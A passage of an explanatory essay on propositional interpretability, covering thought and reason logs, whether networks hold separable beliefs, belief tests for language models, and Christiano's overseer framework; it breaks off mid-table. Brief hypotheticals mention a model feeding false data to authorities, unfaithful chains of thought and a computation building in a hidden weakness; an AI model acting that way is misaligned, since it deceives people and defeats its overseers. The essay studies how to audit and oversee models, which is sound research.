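# Reading out a neural network's beliefs and inferences as statements people can check

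## What a readable record of a network's inference would contain

Propositional interpretability is the attempt to describe what happens inside an artificial neural network as statements that are true or false, such as "the bridge is closed". It is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain in human terms what AI systems compute and why they behave as they do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the field is needed because engineers specify how a network learns, but not what it learns. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) introduced the narrower term in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that anyone who cares about an AI system's safety has to know its goals and its picture of the world, and that a list of topics can't describe either.

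Suppose a haulage firm uses a language model to answer its customers. The model learned in training that a certain bridge closes when the river is above 4 metres. One morning its input includes a river gauge reading of 4.3 metres and the route of a truck, which crosses that bridge. A customer asks about a delivery, and the model replies that the truck will be late. Nobody told it that the bridge was closed. If it reached its answer by reasoning, then before replying it inferred from the gauge reading that the bridge was closed, and from the closure that the truck would be late, but it wrote down neither inference.

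An auditor who wanted to check that reasoning would ask for something like this:

| Line | Statement | Source | Credence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge closes when the river is above 4 metres. | weights | 0.98 | |
| 2 | The river is at 4.3 metres. | input | 0.99 | |
| 3 | The bridge is closed. | inferred | 0.97 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | The truck's route crosses the bridge. | input | 0.99 | |
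| 5 | The truck will be late. | inferred | 0.85 | 3, 4 |

Credence is degree of confidence, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes one standard way to interpret the number, through betting. A credence of 0.85 in line 5 corresponds to paying at most 85 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the truck is late. An auditor can also check whether the numbers are consistent. Lines 1 and 2 together entail line 3, so the credence in line 3 should be at least the credence that both are true, which cannot be lower than 0.98 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.97. A credence of 0.6 in line 3 would indicate either an error in the record or inconsistent credences in the network. Line 5 has a lower credence because the truck might still arrive on time if the bridge is closed, since the driver may know a detour.

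### Weights, activations and the residual stream

The network need not contain any of these lines as a sentence. It calculates with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one question to the next. The network computes the activations for each input, at each layer, or stage of the calculation. The rule about the bridge has to be in the weights somehow, since the input does not mention it, while the river's level this morning can only be in the activations.

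A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. The model produced the reply "late" this way.

Most current language models are transformers. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues set out the now usual picture of it in 2021, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of such models: each layer reads from the stream and writes back to it by addition. If h stands for the stream at one token, the step at layer ℓ is

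h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ).

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's numbers separately and, according to Barez and colleagues, often retrieves facts. After the last layer, the model rescales the finished stream, multiplies it by a single matrix, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula.

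In the simplest version of the bridge case, attention would carry the 4.3 from the gauge reading to the start of the reply, an MLP in a middle layer would supply the rule, and a later layer would add a pattern of numbers that represents the closed bridge. A real network may spread each of these steps over many layers, or reach "late" in a different way.

### Why a list of concepts is not enough

Much interpretability research involves looking for features, which Barez and colleagues define as structures in activation space that predict the presence of a concept and affect behaviour connected with it. A concept is a reusable unit of information, such as "bridge" or "the colour red". Suppose a feature-finding tool reports that *bridge*, *river*, *closed*, *truck* and *late* were all active before the model replied. The auditor can learn from this which concepts the calculation involved, but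 not what the network believed about them. The same five concepts could be active if the network had concluded that the bridge was not closed and the truck would not be late.

A list of active concepts leaves out the proposition, a claim that can be true or false. Chalmers gives the example of "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Both draw on the concepts *kill* and *humans*, so an auditor who finds those two concepts active still cannot tell which phrase the network represents. Negation might have its own feature, which a longer list would include. Word order is harder to recover. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) imagine a network that represents a scene by adding up one vector (a list of numbers) for each thing in it. A duck perched on a capybara then gets the same sum as a capybara on a duck.

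Networks could avoid the collision by transforming the two vectors differently before adding them, a scheme that Wattenberg and Viégas discuss. With two fixed matrices A and B, the pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By, while (y, x) becomes Ay + Bx, which is generally a different vector. But someone searching the network for features would then find two vectors for "duck", one for each position, that look unrelated, and couldn't tell that they belong together without knowing A and B. In 2024 Wattenberg and Viégas left open which of the mechanisms they surveyed, if any, real networks use.

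### Belief, goal, supposition

A record that gives only the right proposition is incomplete, because a system can use the same proposition in different ways. If the haulage model believes that the bridge is closed, it warns the customer. If one of its goals is for the bridge to be closed, it may act to bring that about, for example by passing a false gauge reading to the authorities. If it merely supposes that the bridge is closed, it may work out that the truck would then be late, but still tell the customer that the truck is on time. Philosophers call belief, desire, supposition and the like propositional attitudes.

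People commonly distinguish belief from desire by what counts as a mistake. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed when it is open is mistaken in a way that someone who wants it closed is not. Belief differs from supposition in its consequences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes beliefs as fixed points in deliberation, which means that a believer is disposed to treat the claim as true wherever it is relevant, in inference and in action.

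A belief in a network is a state that represents a proposition as true and that later computation uses as true. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. Chalmers allows a similarly minimal notion, under which a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70. It is disputed whether networks have states that meet even the minimal definition above, with one state for each proposition.

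Both halves of the definition matter. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes what a model knows from what people can learn by examining it. A model's internal states may contain information without being states of knowledge. Similarly, an engineer can learn from a river gauge whether the bridge is closed, but the gauge does nothing with that information. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) include use among their conditions for calling an internal state a belief, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Uniformity means that the network represents truth in the same way across different subjects. They hold that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone.

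Beliefs also differ in whether they are active. People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. Chalmers applies this distinction to networks, placing inactive attitudes in the weights and active ones in the activations. While the haulage model is answering a question about an invoice, the rule about the bridge is only a stored belief. When the gauge reading activates the rule, it becomes an active belief as well. Line 3 of the table, "The bridge is closed", was in neither the weights nor the input, assuming the model had met no report of this morning's closure. A new conclusion like this is much harder to read out than a remembered fact because it exists only in the activations, for the length of one computation.

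### Thought logs and reason logs

Chalmers calls a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and similar states a thought log. A program would produce the log from facts about the network's computation and perhaps some facts about its surroundings. In his toy example, a chess player's log has four entries: the goal of winning, the judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

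The format of an entry comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined working out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from complete knowledge of Karl as a physical system. Each of Lewis's entries lists the attitude, its degree, the time, a sentence, and the context in which that sentence expresses the proposition believed or desired. The entry for line 3 might read: the network believes, to degree 0.97, at the token where the reply begins, what "the bridge is closed" expresses in talk about road traffic. The context is needed because the same sentence can express different propositions. In talk about road traffic, "the bridge is closed" means that trucks can't cross, but a ship's captain could say it of a drawbridge that is down, which trucks can cross.

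Nobody has ever had the complete knowledge of Karl that Lewis assumed, but researchers can record nearly every number in a network's computation. Chalmers therefore thinks the exercise is worth attempting for AI, though he acknowledged in early 2025 that no broad and reliable technique for it existed yet.

A reason log is a thought log that also links an earlier state to a later one whenever the earlier state played a substantial role in producing the later one. The table above is a small reason log, and without its last column it would be only a thought log. That column is easy to undervalue because readers who see "the bridge is closed" above "the truck will be late" assume the first is the reason for the second without being told. Chalmers also describes mechanism logging, which would add the parts of the network responsible for each state.

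A complete log is arguably impossible because it would never end. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Chalmers notes that a system which believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, however unrelated. He suggests limiting the log to active states, to the most significant states on some scale, or to states that answer a query. Each option has a drawback. For example, a log of active states would omit a stored belief that matters later, and a log based on queries would include only what somebody thought to ask about.

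Restricting the log to active states does not fully settle its length either. Some philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, count a claim as implicitly believed if it can be swiftly derived from one that the mind explicitly represents, and swiftness is a matter of degree. The table, for example, has no line saying that 4.3 is more than 4, though the network presumably had to register this to apply the rule. Most readers would not miss that line, but it would be the one to check if the model were poor at comparing decimals. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises a more radical worry, that several incompatible lists of beliefs might fit the same system equally well, so that no single log is the correct one.

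### Four questions for any record

Whatever method produces a record like the one above, an auditor can put the same questions to it:

1. Does each statement match what the internal state represents?
2. Did that state help to cause the conclusion?
3. Is anything important missing?
4. Does the conclusion follow from premises that are true?

A record can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose the haulage model does have an active belief that the bridge is closed, but replies "late" because it is Friday, and Friday deliveries in its training data were mostly late. Line 3 correctly describes the network, but the link from line 3 to line 5 is false. A closer reading of the same activations would not reveal this, since the belief is there. An intervention might reveal it by replacing the activations that represent a closed bridge with ones that represent an open bridge, then letting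 the computation continue to see whether the reply changes. If the model still answers "late", the link is doubtful but not refuted, because the bridge and the day of the week may each have been enough to produce that answer.

Conversely, a wrong translation can pass the causal test. Line 2 gives the river's level, but the internal state may represent only that *the gauge reads* 4.3 metres. Lowering the figure to 3.1 would still change the reply to "on time", as line 2 predicts. To distinguish the two translations, we can add to the input that the gauge is broken. A network that tracked the river's level would then become less confident in it, whereas a state that represents only the gauge's reading would not need to change.

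A record can mislead by omission even if every line and link in it is correct. Suppose the closed bridge raised the model's credence that the truck would be late to 0.6, and the driver's foreign surname, which was also in the input, raised it further to 0.85. A record that lists only the bridge contains nothing false, but it omits the surname's influence, which an auditor would most want to know about.

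Checking the truth and logic of the network's reasoning is a separate task, which requires looking at the river and the bridge. Perhaps engineers raised the deck last year and the bridge now closes at 5 metres. The record may then accurately show how the network reasoned from an outdated premise to a false conclusion. Much of the record's purpose is to help people catch such errors. An inference can also be wrong when its premises are true. If the bridge were shut for repairs and the network concluded from the closure that the river must be above 4 metres, it would be using line 1 backwards.

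The hardest case for an auditor is a record that does well only on the last question. A second language model, shown the input and the reply and asked for an explanation, could write all five lines of the table from general knowledge, without access to the first model's activations. Its explanation could match a genuine reason log word for word. But the premises might also all be true and the argument good when the first model had actually based its reply on the day of the week. A model's own chain of thought can have the same weakness. Chalmers notes that chains of thought are often inaccurate about the internal process and probably leave much of it out.

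## Whether networks hold separate beliefs that could be listed

The record for the haulage model has five lines, and each is meant to correspond to something in the network. If no state in the network stands for "the bridge is closed" in particular, line 3 describes nothing, and it makes no sense to ask whether line 5 depends on it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks have no such separate states. Connectionism models the mind as a network of simple connected units. Eliminativism about a category of things is the claim that they do not exist, as chemists concluded about phlogiston. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if connectionist models of a certain kind give the right account of human memory, then people have no beliefs, but they took no position on whether the models are right.

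### Beliefs that can be active or idle

Ramsey and colleagues start from the assumptions behind everyday explanations of behaviour, which they call propositional modularity. People treat beliefs as separate items that come and go one at a time and cause other beliefs and actions. For example, someone can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

Their main example is Inspector Clouseau. A butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either fact is enough to conclude that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one Clouseau used, and that he might have known about the hotel for months without using that knowledge in this inference. The "rests on" column of a reason log depends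 on the same assumption, since it is supposed to record whether the closed bridge or the fact that it was Friday produced the reply "late".

To show what a system without separate beliefs might look like, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify ten propositions as true and six as false. They encoded each proposition as sixteen binary digits, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit, where a value near 1 meant "true" and a value near 0 meant "false". They trained it until its output was consistently above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalized beyond these propositions, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

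With the usual full connections, Network A has 68 weights and 5 biases (constants added to the units' totals). Each answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number affects many answers. In a semantic network, an older kind of memory model, each proposition has its own node, which a programmer can delete without changing the rest. A programmer cannot delete "Dogs have fur" from Network A this way. Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular group of differences corresponded to the added proposition. They also argued that the possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" have no feature common to all of them that a connectionist could describe in terms of weights and units.

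### Finding a belief in a pattern

One reply is that the propositions might have separate codes that are hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the addresses can still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out such a code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought the burden of proof lay with the critic.

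Research since then has made the possibility easier to take seriously. The AI researcher Peter Hase, interviewed by Filan, in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, describes a shift from looking for single neurons to looking for directions, that is, particular combinations of neurons. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose two units carry two items of information, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). If the first item has strength 3 and the second has strength 2, the activations are

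3 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (5, 1).

Both units contribute to both items, but half the sum of their activations still gives the first item's value, 3, and half the difference gives the second's, 2. Adding (1, 1) to the activations raises the first item to 4 and leaves the second unchanged. So a proposition can have a state of its own even if every unit contributes to many propositions. Four hidden units allow only four directions that are fully independent in this way, while a large language model has thousands of dimensions. That doesn't settle whether such a model has separable states for whole propositions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists as an open problem whether and how models build propositional representations from smaller parts.

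Critics also proposed that a belief is a pattern of activation. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), and another proposition produces another pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that people keep their beliefs when they aren't thinking about them, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the input. They added that a network has only one pattern at a time.

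That is a good objection to treating activation patterns as stored beliefs. It is a much weaker objection to a log of active beliefs, such as line 3 of the haulage record, because active beliefs are supposed to be temporary. The limit of one pattern at a time also matters less in a transformer, whose residual stream has room for many directions at every token. However, Network A also produces a pattern for "Fish have legs", which it classifies as false. A pattern therefore isn't a belief if it only shows which sentence the network has received.

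### Belief without a separate part

The critics' remaining proposal was that a stored belief is a disposition, the network's tendency to produce a certain pattern when it is given the proposition. A sugar cube is soluble even when no water is nearby, and a network could likewise have the tendency while processing something else. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that dispositions last, but denied that they are separate causes. The same weights produce all of them, so nobody can say that the disposition about the hotel contributed to an inference while the one about the train did not.

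Many philosophers would say a system can have beliefs even if they can't be separated and listed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and desire, from dispositionalism, which defines these states by tendencies to behave or to form other mental states, to representationalism, which requires internal representations. Under almost all the theories it considers, language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) could have beliefs. Chalmers argues that a system can have propositional attitudes without a "language of thought", an inner code resembling sentences, and without an architecture built around beliefs. He thinks beliefs and desires will remain central to how people explain one another even if people are connectionist systems. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* draws a comparison with physics, where quantum theory does not vindicate the everyday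 picture of tables and chairs but gives no reason to deny that they exist.

These replies make it reasonable to say that Network A believes that dogs have fur, even if no single part of it stands for that belief, just as a table can exist without any particle that stands for it. They don't answer the question about Clouseau, because an auditor who wants to know whether the closed bridge or the fact that it was Friday produced the reply needs two things that can be varied separately. The 1990 argument is therefore a weaker objection to a thought log than to a reason log.

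### What gives a state its meaning

If an auditor does find a separable state in the haulage model, they still have to work out which proposition it represents. Chalmers groups most answers around two principles. On the information account, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. For example, some neurons in the visual system respond strongly to edges at a certain angle, so they represent such edges. On the use account, a state represents whatever it causes the system to deal with in later processing and behaviour. If strengthening a state makes a model talk about cats or look for them, this is evidence that the state represents cats. Researchers use probes mainly to detect information, and interventions to test use.

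In the simplest version of the bridge example, both accounts give the same result. The state is present when the bridge is closed and absent when it is open, and it leads the model to predict delays and suggest the detour. But in the raised-deck case, the bridge now closes at 5 metres and the river is at 4.3. The state still appears whenever the river passes 4 metres, and the model still predicts a delay and answers no when asked whether a cyclist can get across.

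An information account based on present correlations now assigns the state the content "the river is above 4 metres". This is true, and the network's mistake is to infer a delay from it. On the use account, the state represents "the bridge is closed", which is false, and the inference from it is sound. An auditor would record a different error under each account, and perhaps ask for a different correction. Teleological versions of the information account use the correlations during training, but these do not decide between the two contents in this case, because in training the river was above 4 metres exactly when the bridge was closed.

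Each account also has a general weakness. If a state represents whatever it correlates with, it is hard to see how it could ever be wrong. A state that appears both when the river is high and when the gauge jams would correlate with "the river is high or the gauge has jammed", and would be true in both cases. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding therefore adds a third requirement, that a state must be able to misrepresent. Herrmann and Levinstein think any genuine representation of truth already meets this requirement. An account based on use can leave a state's content indeterminate, because "the bridge is closed" and "the bridge is impassable" might lead to the same replies in every case anyone tests. Chalmers notes that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, where use does better, and that theorists increasingly combine the two.

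*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that decoding information from a model's state does not show that the model uses it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply informational, causal, structural and teleological theories of representation to language models. The 2024 preprint of their paper concludes that the models have robust internal representations, but leaves open whether they also have robust dispositions to act.

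### Four tests for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein turn these ideas into conditions that a researcher could test. Here each condition has a failure from the bridge case beside it:

| Condition | What it requires | A state that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Where the model ought to know the answer, the state mostly separates truths from falsehoods. | It marks the bridge as open or closed at random. |
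| Coherence | The verdicts are consistent, cover combined sentences and survive rephrasing. | It marks both "the bridge is closed" and "the bridge is not closed" as true. |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across subjects. | It marks truth one way for bridges and the opposite way for invoices. |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as a belief, in working out its output. | It tracks closures perfectly, but nothing later depends on it. |

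The conditions are matters of degree, so the accuracy condition allows some false beliefs, such as the one about the raised bridge. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Researchers can only test accuracy on settled questions, where other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that one set of truth probes fell from over 80% accuracy to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences.

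Coherence can be tested without known answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state can't mark both "it is even" and "it is odd" as true. However, a state that tracks some other property, such as what most Westerners believe, can also pass this test. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity, the requirement that a network represent truth the same way across subjects, on practical grounds. An auditor who wants to read beliefs on subjects with no known answers can't train a probe on those subjects, and so needs a method developed on other subjects to carry over. A network might track truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth.

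Testing whether a model uses an internal state as a belief requires changing that state and seeing how the model behaves. In one imagined example, a model has to choose what to take out in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, this is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. It is harder to say in general how behaviour should change, since true beliefs are as useful to a model that intends to deceive as to one that intends to inform.

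Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, have since applied these conditions to several models. The "heads" are the separate units that make up an attention step. The study used probes to find directions in the models' activations, and changing activations along those directions reliably changed behaviour. Training probes on varied data gave directions for truth that were consistent across subjects. These results are encouraging for reading out individual beliefs, but coherence was only moderate, which is a real limitation for a record used to check inferences.

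### Environment, rival lists and changing answers

Suppose two haulage firms in different towns run copies of the same model. Each town has a bridge with the same name and closing rule, and one morning both models receive the same input. Their activations are identical, but each model's belief is about the bridge in its own town. If one bridge is closed and the other has just reopened, one belief is true and the other is false. So the activations alone do not determine what either model believes. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the general point in 1975 by imagining a planet where the liquid people call "water" has a different chemical composition.

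Chalmers suggests that the interpreter can take facts about the environment as part of the input, or report only narrow content, the part of a state's content that depends on the system's internal condition. When those facts are missing, the interpreter can often use a description instead, such as "the clear liquid around here" for "water". An auditor of the haulage model could write "the bridge on this truck's route" and look up which bridge that is.

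*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a stronger version of the objection and rejects the idea that relations between concepts are enough to give them meaning. Someone may use "and" according to the rules for joining and separating claims, but "and" expresses conjunction only if the items it joins already have content. If that is right, mapping how a network's states depend on one another would not by itself show what any of them is about. Combining use with information is a possible reply, because a correlation between a state and the river would tie part of the structure to the world. People disagree about whether training on text creates the right kind of ties. Chalmers thinks that language models can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world, and that they arguably inherit meanings from the language they use.

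Another objection is that several sets of beliefs may fit the same behaviour. Suppose the haulage model also chooses routes, and takes the detour when the expected cost of trying the bridge is higher than the cost of the detour. If its credence that the bridge is closed is 0.9 and turning back costs $100, the expected cost is $90. The expected cost is also $90 if the credence is 0.3 and turning back costs $300, so for any given detour cost the model would choose the same route in both cases. Filan mentions a general form of the problem, Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, which changes a system's probabilities and preferences together without changing its behaviour.

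As a remedy, Hase suggests requiring that beliefs be accurate. If the bridge turns out to be closed in nine such cases out of ten, 0.9 is the better interpretation. He would also vary the evidence while holding the model's desires fixed, though he notes that researchers don't yet know what language models treat as evidence. Access to the internals also helps. The philosopher Donald Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to work from, but someone who can read activations may find a state that changes with the river gauge and not with the price of a delay. This would favour some lists of beliefs over others, but it wouldn't guarantee that only one remains.

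Language models also change their answers. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) used branching adversarial dialogues to test models' commitments in science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. Across these models, they found conversations in which a model reversed or suspended such commitments. A model that can be talked out of basic geography may not have believed it in the first place.

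Chalmers answers that a model which consistently gives the same wrong answer probably has a false belief. If its answer depends on the wording, it may be in the state that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, or it may have beliefs relative to a context. Hase says the model may instead be imitating different people, answering one version of a question as an educated liberal would and another as a conservative expert would. Its answers would then conflict even though it was modelling both speakers well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single underlying belief state could explain and predict a model's different outputs, and finds that attributing beliefs can be a useful abstraction. This evidence concerns prediction, so a sceptic could accept it and still deny that the models believe anything.

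A log of a single computation requires a state that lasts long enough for the inference to use it. Stability between conversations matters less. The haulage model may believe that the bridge is closed while it writes one reply, and give a different answer tomorrow. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time, though they allow that it may be reasonable to require some stability within one run.

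### What an auditor could do on each view

If large language models, like Network A, have no separate beliefs for the lines of a reason log to describe, better instruments will not produce a correct log. An auditor would then have to test the model's behaviour widely and study its computations without translating them into beliefs. Chalmers accepts that algorithmic explanations often predict better, but he thinks they fail to show why a system acted as it did.

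On a dispositional view, the auditor can list the model's beliefs without examining its internals, by asking about the bridge in many wordings and checking whether the model's routes match its answers. Links between beliefs are harder to establish this way, because removing the gauge reading from the input raises the same problem with the Friday.

An auditor who has found only a correlation should write that the network carries information about the bridge closure. To write that the network believes the bridge is closed, the auditor would also need to show that an intervention changes the reply in the expected way and that the method works on subjects like this one. Within the same model, some influences may be separable while others are not. The haulage model could have a separable state for the closed bridge, while its tendency to expect delays for drivers with foreign surnames is spread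 through weights that do many other things. The log would then list the bridge closure but might omit the surname, even though both affected the reply.

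## Following a network's deductions when its concepts may not be ours

An auditor may be unable to read a network's beliefs even if the network has a separate state for each one. The haulage model's states happen to correspond to short English sentences about a river and a bridge, but another system might reach its conclusions through quantities that nobody has a word for. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether one system, the overseer, could know everything that an observer might reasonably describe another computation as believing. He gave a preliminary definition, calling an overseer "ascription universal" if it could do this for any computation. His examples start with reasoning that an overseer can follow line by line and become steadily harder to translate.

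### What the overseer has to match

Ascribing beliefs to the overseer is simple. It answers questions in English, and Christiano takes its answers to be its beliefs, assuming that it is honest. The other computation may not answer questions at all, so he suggests several ways to interpret it. One is to assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it must believe for its moves to make sense, such as that Black wins a certain line of play. Another is to look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, then it arguably knows that the number is prime. Christiano was unsure whether anyone could make this method precise, because it involves imagining that a fact of arithmetic were different.

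These methods can produce different lists of beliefs for the same program, which is the indeterminacy that philosophers worry about. Christiano does not choose between the lists, but requires the overseer to be at least as well informed as someone who holds the beliefs on any reasonable list. Roughly, a list is reasonable if the interpreter did not do the difficult reasoning needed to produce it. Suppose a program copies the river gauge's reading to a screen. An interpreter who knows the rule for closing the bridge could work out that the bridge is closed, but could not reasonably attribute that conclusion to the program.

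"Better informed" cannot mean more accurate about everything, because true information sometimes moves an estimate the wrong way. Someone who learns that the river is at 4.3 metres becomes more confident that the bridge is closed, and on a day when it happens to be open they become less accurate. Christiano therefore defines the comparison by what a third party would trust. The overseer epistemically dominates the computation, from an auditor's standpoint, if an auditor who learned what both of them believe would always adopt the overseer's estimate. In symbols,

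E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ],

where E is the auditor's expectation, E_A is the overseer's, X is any quantity within fixed limits, and Φ is any suitably simple fact about what the overseer and the computation believe. If the overseer's credence in the closed bridge is 0.9 and the network's is 0.2, the auditor adopts 0.9. The 0.2 makes no further difference, because the auditor expects the overseer to have taken account of whatever led the network to it.

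This condition is demanding because the auditor has to prefer the overseer's estimates to their own, so the overseer must know everything that the auditor knows. Christiano regards this as a flaw in his definition and hopes that a better one will avoid it. Dominance also does not guarantee that the overseer is always right, since a computation can make a lucky guess. It does protect against foreseeable tricks. For example, if the computation designs a computer with a hidden weakness that an attacker could use, the auditor can expect the overseer to know about the weakness too.

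No single overseer could dominate every computation, because some computation is always more sophisticated than the overseer. Christiano therefore imagines a family of overseers, each only slightly more powerful than the computation it examines and perhaps able to inspect that computation's weights and activations. One candidate is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. He thought none of his candidates would be universal without further ideas, so the cases below describe what a very good reasoner could do in principle.

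### Deductions that an overseer can replay

In the easiest case, a computation tries out many programs on past questions with known answers, keeps one that predicts well, and uses it on new questions. That program takes facts from the context of the question, adds some axioms, makes a short series of deductions, and gives an answer that fits the result. Christiano's examples of axioms are the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying.

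Suppose the program answers questions about the haulage firm's bridge, and has two axioms: the pumps under the bridge flood when the river passes 4 metres, and the bridge closes when the pumps flood. Given a reading of 4.3 metres, it derives that the pumps have flooded, then that the bridge is closed, and prints only "closed". An overseer that can see the program and the past questions could recover the unprinted step as follows:

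1. It repeats the program's deductions for each past question and notes which answer the axioms predict.
2. It calculates how probable the recorded answers would be if the axioms were true.
3. It uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating credences on evidence, to decide how far to trust the axioms.
4. It applies the axioms to the new reading and obtains each of the program's conclusions, including the one about the pumps.

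A made-up example shows how quickly trust in the axioms can grow. Suppose there are 20 independent yes-or-no questions, and every recorded answer matches the axioms' prediction. Each match has probability 0.95 if the axioms hold and 0.5 if they do not. The probability of 20 matches is then 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, if the axioms hold, and 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, if they do not. The matches are therefore about 376,000 times as likely if the axioms hold. If the overseer initially gave the axioms a 1 in 10,000 chance, the odds move from 9,999 to 1 against them to about 38 to 1 in their favour, a credence of about 0.97. After ten matches, the credence would be only about 0.06. Twenty questions about the same flood would be much weaker evidence, because the answers would not be independent.

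The calculation compares the axioms only with guessing. Suppose the pumps never flood and the council orders the bridge closed whenever the river passes 4 metres. Axioms about the council would predict the same 20 answers with the same probabilities. If the overseer also gave these axioms 1 chance in 10,000 at the start, each set would end with a credence of about 0.49. Further questions about closures would leave the two sets equally credible, even though only one implies that the pumps are under water.

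The search could have found a program that used either set, since it rewarded only correct answers. The overseer can tell from reading this program that it reasons about pumps, but only someone who looked at the pumps could tell that they had not flooded. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that establishing what a model's mechanisms reveal about the world requires evidence from beyond the study of models.

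### Facts that a simulation never states

Deductions are easy to replay because each step is already a statement. In the next case, the search finds a program that is a physical simulation. It sets up a situation, uses a model of the dynamics to calculate what happens, and reads its answer from the final state. An overseer can judge the dynamics the same way as the axioms, by running the simulation on past questions and checking how well it predicts the answers.

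Christiano imagines an atom-by-atom simulation of a room that contains two people, Alice and Bob. The state of the simulation is a list of positions and velocities. The list may determine whether Bob is about to leave the room, but nothing in it is labelled "Bob" or "leaving", so an overseer cannot yet read from it what the simulation implies about things people have words for.

To get from atoms to people, the overseer needs a bridging hypothesis, a claim about how low-level facts in the computation correspond to high-level facts about the world. One such hypothesis might be that a certain cluster of atoms is Bob. If the overseer knows from other evidence that Bob left at noon, and the cluster crosses the simulated doorway at noon, the hypothesis explains something it wasn't designed to explain. A hypothesis that picked out half of Bob and half of his chair would soon fail such tests, because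 the two halves would separate.

Christiano hopes that the overseer can avoid searching through every possible grouping of atoms, which would be infeasible. The original search chose this physics because it helped answer questions about people and objects, so some of the correspondence must already be present in how the program sets up the situation and reads off the answer. Finding the rest might then take little more computation than finding the physics did.

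Whether the simulation believes anything about Bob is debatable. It has no state for "Bob is leaving" that later computation uses, and the interpreter may have to do a lot of work to extract the information. Christiano acknowledged that this case tests what counts as a reasonable ascription of belief, and assumed for the sake of argument that some reasonable method ascribes such beliefs to the simulation. That assumption is cautious when the aim is safety, since an overseer that knows too much does no harm. In a reason log, however, the assumption could add lines for inferences that the computation never made.

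### A matrix with unlabelled rows

In the simulation, the overseer at least knows what an atom is. Christiano's third case is a program that reasons in a way few people would recognize as reasoning. It forecasts one thing, such as whether the stock market will rise today, by filling in a matrix, a square table of numbers, and outputting the number in the top left corner.

Each row, and the matching column, corresponds to a claim that is either true or false. Let X equal 1 if one claim is true and 0 if it is false, and define Y the same way for another claim. The entry where the row for X meets the column for Y is meant to be E[XY], the expected value of X times Y. Since the product is 1 only when both X and Y are 1, E[XY] is the probability that both claims are true. On the diagonal, E[XX] is the probability that the claim for X is true.

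In a small version for the bridge, X stands for "the river is above 4 metres", Y for "the closing rule is in force" and Z for "the bridge is closed". The program outputs its credence in Z.

| | Z: bridge closed | X: river high | Y: rule in force |
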